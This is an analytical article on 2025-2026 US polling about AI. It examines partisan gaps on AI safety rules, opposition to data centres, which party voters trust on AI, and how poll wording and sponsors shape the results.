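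Trump strongly supported building data centres, so Republican voters' resistance to them is good evidence that these voters do not take all their opinions about AI from him. They may have disagreed with him because a data centre is a specific building that people can see or imagine, and it makes noise and uses water. A test for dangerous capabilities is much more abstract, so voters might rely more on their party when judging one.

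The polls measure an association between opposing data centres and supporting Democrats, so three political scientists could disagree about whether the issue helped the party in the midterms. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults described by The Conversation (2026), 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25, and opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a voter who was already angry with Trump might have come to oppose data centres because he promoted them.

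CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

The reasons people gave in the August survey for opposing data centres had little to do with catastrophe. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, which could include fears about dangerous systems. The CBS News exit poll also found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, but it did not establish what harm they had in mind.

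### Where the gap is widest

The main results can be set beside one another, with the caution that the samples, dates and wording differ.

| Statement or opinion | Source and date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety measures and approval before release | Transformer, January 2025 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60 | 53 | 7 |
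| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, summer 2026 | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 75 | 68 | 7 |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Oppose data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Oppose data centres in their community | The Conversation, August 2026 | 76 | 52 | 24 |
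| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86 | 18 | 68 |

The gaps between Democrats and Republicans are small on the questions closest to catastrophic risk and larger on the environment, data centres and Trump. The parties differ by 54 points on whether global warming has begun, which is more than twice the largest AI gap that does not involve Trump. Annenberg found 9-point gaps both on whether AI would harm privacy and on whether it would harm children's safety online, compared with 21 points on the environment. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the environment before AI became prominent, and they seem to have applied those views to AI.

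This makes it unlikely that fear of catastrophe is the main source of the partisan gap. However, the two most direct questions, on approval before release and on the threat to humanity, date from early 2025, before Democrats became the more concerned party in Pew's series. Partisan differences on them may have grown since then. The June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute found only negligible differences on mandatory tests, which suggests that they have not grown much, but the institute benefits from showing agreement between the parties.

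### Which party do voters trust?

Polls do not show a clear lead for either party on AI, although the Democratic strategist Rob Flaherty said that Trump's opposition to regulation had given Democrats one. In an NBC News poll from early March 2026, 20 percent of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were, according to a story that The Greek Courier (2026) republished. Another 33 percent said neither party was good at it, and 24 percent said the two were about the same. In a late September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent chose Democrats, 21 percent chose Republicans and 39 percent chose neither.

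Two other September polls gave opposite results. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports described a "significant advantage" for Democrats in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. These conflicting results suggest that most voters had not yet firmly associated the issue with either party. AP-NORC also found that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

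Democrats may have a clearer advantage on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on the issue among voters in battleground areas. The poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants politicians to pay attention to such results, so it needs confirmation from an independent pollster.

### How wording and sponsors change the answers

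AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 52 percent of likely voters in the September survey. The September survey allowed people to say they were not sure, and 29 percent did. In AP-NORC's results, 98 percent of adults either approved or disapproved. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to whether people without an opinion had to choose a side.

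Poll results also depend on whether people must choose between goals. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Voters had to choose one, so the results don't show how many wanted both. When AP-NORC had people rate goals separately, 8 in 10 considered human control very important, and nearly half said the same of competition with China. A senator who relied only on the Fox result could easily underestimate how persuasive the argument about China would be in a debate on a bill.

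Wording also affects what polls imply about preemption. In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose the federal government, while only 15 percent of each party chose the states. When Fox News offered more options, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent chose Congress, and 28 percent preferred that the industry oversee itself. Neither poll asked whether Congress should cancel existing state laws, so legislators can't tell from either how voters would react to the trade of preemption for mandatory audits.

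The gap can even reverse on a different subject. After the midterms, Sacred Heart University polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about misleading political content made with AI. More than 75 percent of Republicans were concerned, compared with 69 percent of Democrats, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026).

Sponsors influence results mostly through the questions they choose and the findings they publicise. The AI Policy Institute's figure of 74 percent support for an approval board came from a question whose main alternative was to put no regulatory burden on developers. Someone who wanted light rules, such as a duty to publish test results, had no good option and might have chosen the board. The identical figures for the two parties are still informative, because both had the same choices, but actual support is probably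 lower than 74 percent.

Even a pollster without a policy goal has to choose which part of a result to emphasize. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) announced its first survey, it correctly reported that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans, so a newspaper could have described the same result as a deep partisan divide.

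### An issue with little weight in elections

Few people based their vote on AI in 2026. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet the CBS News exit poll found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both results can be true if people chose their single most important reason in the first poll and rated a particular issue in the second. A voter who cares about data centres, electricity bills and inflation may name only inflation when asked for one reason.

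AI was becoming more important to voters but was still a low priority. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Opinions about AI are also not very stable. Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another. For data centres, this means that people's first answers accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in their second ones. Some people had real reasons to change their minds, as data centres were in the news, but others were probably giving whatever answer came to mind.

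Such opinions could change quickly if party leaders took opposing sides on a safety bill. Until they do, a Republican senator who votes for mandatory audits would be doing what most Republican voters say they want. Few of those voters would be likely to notice the vote, although the companies that would have to pay for the audits would notice immediately.
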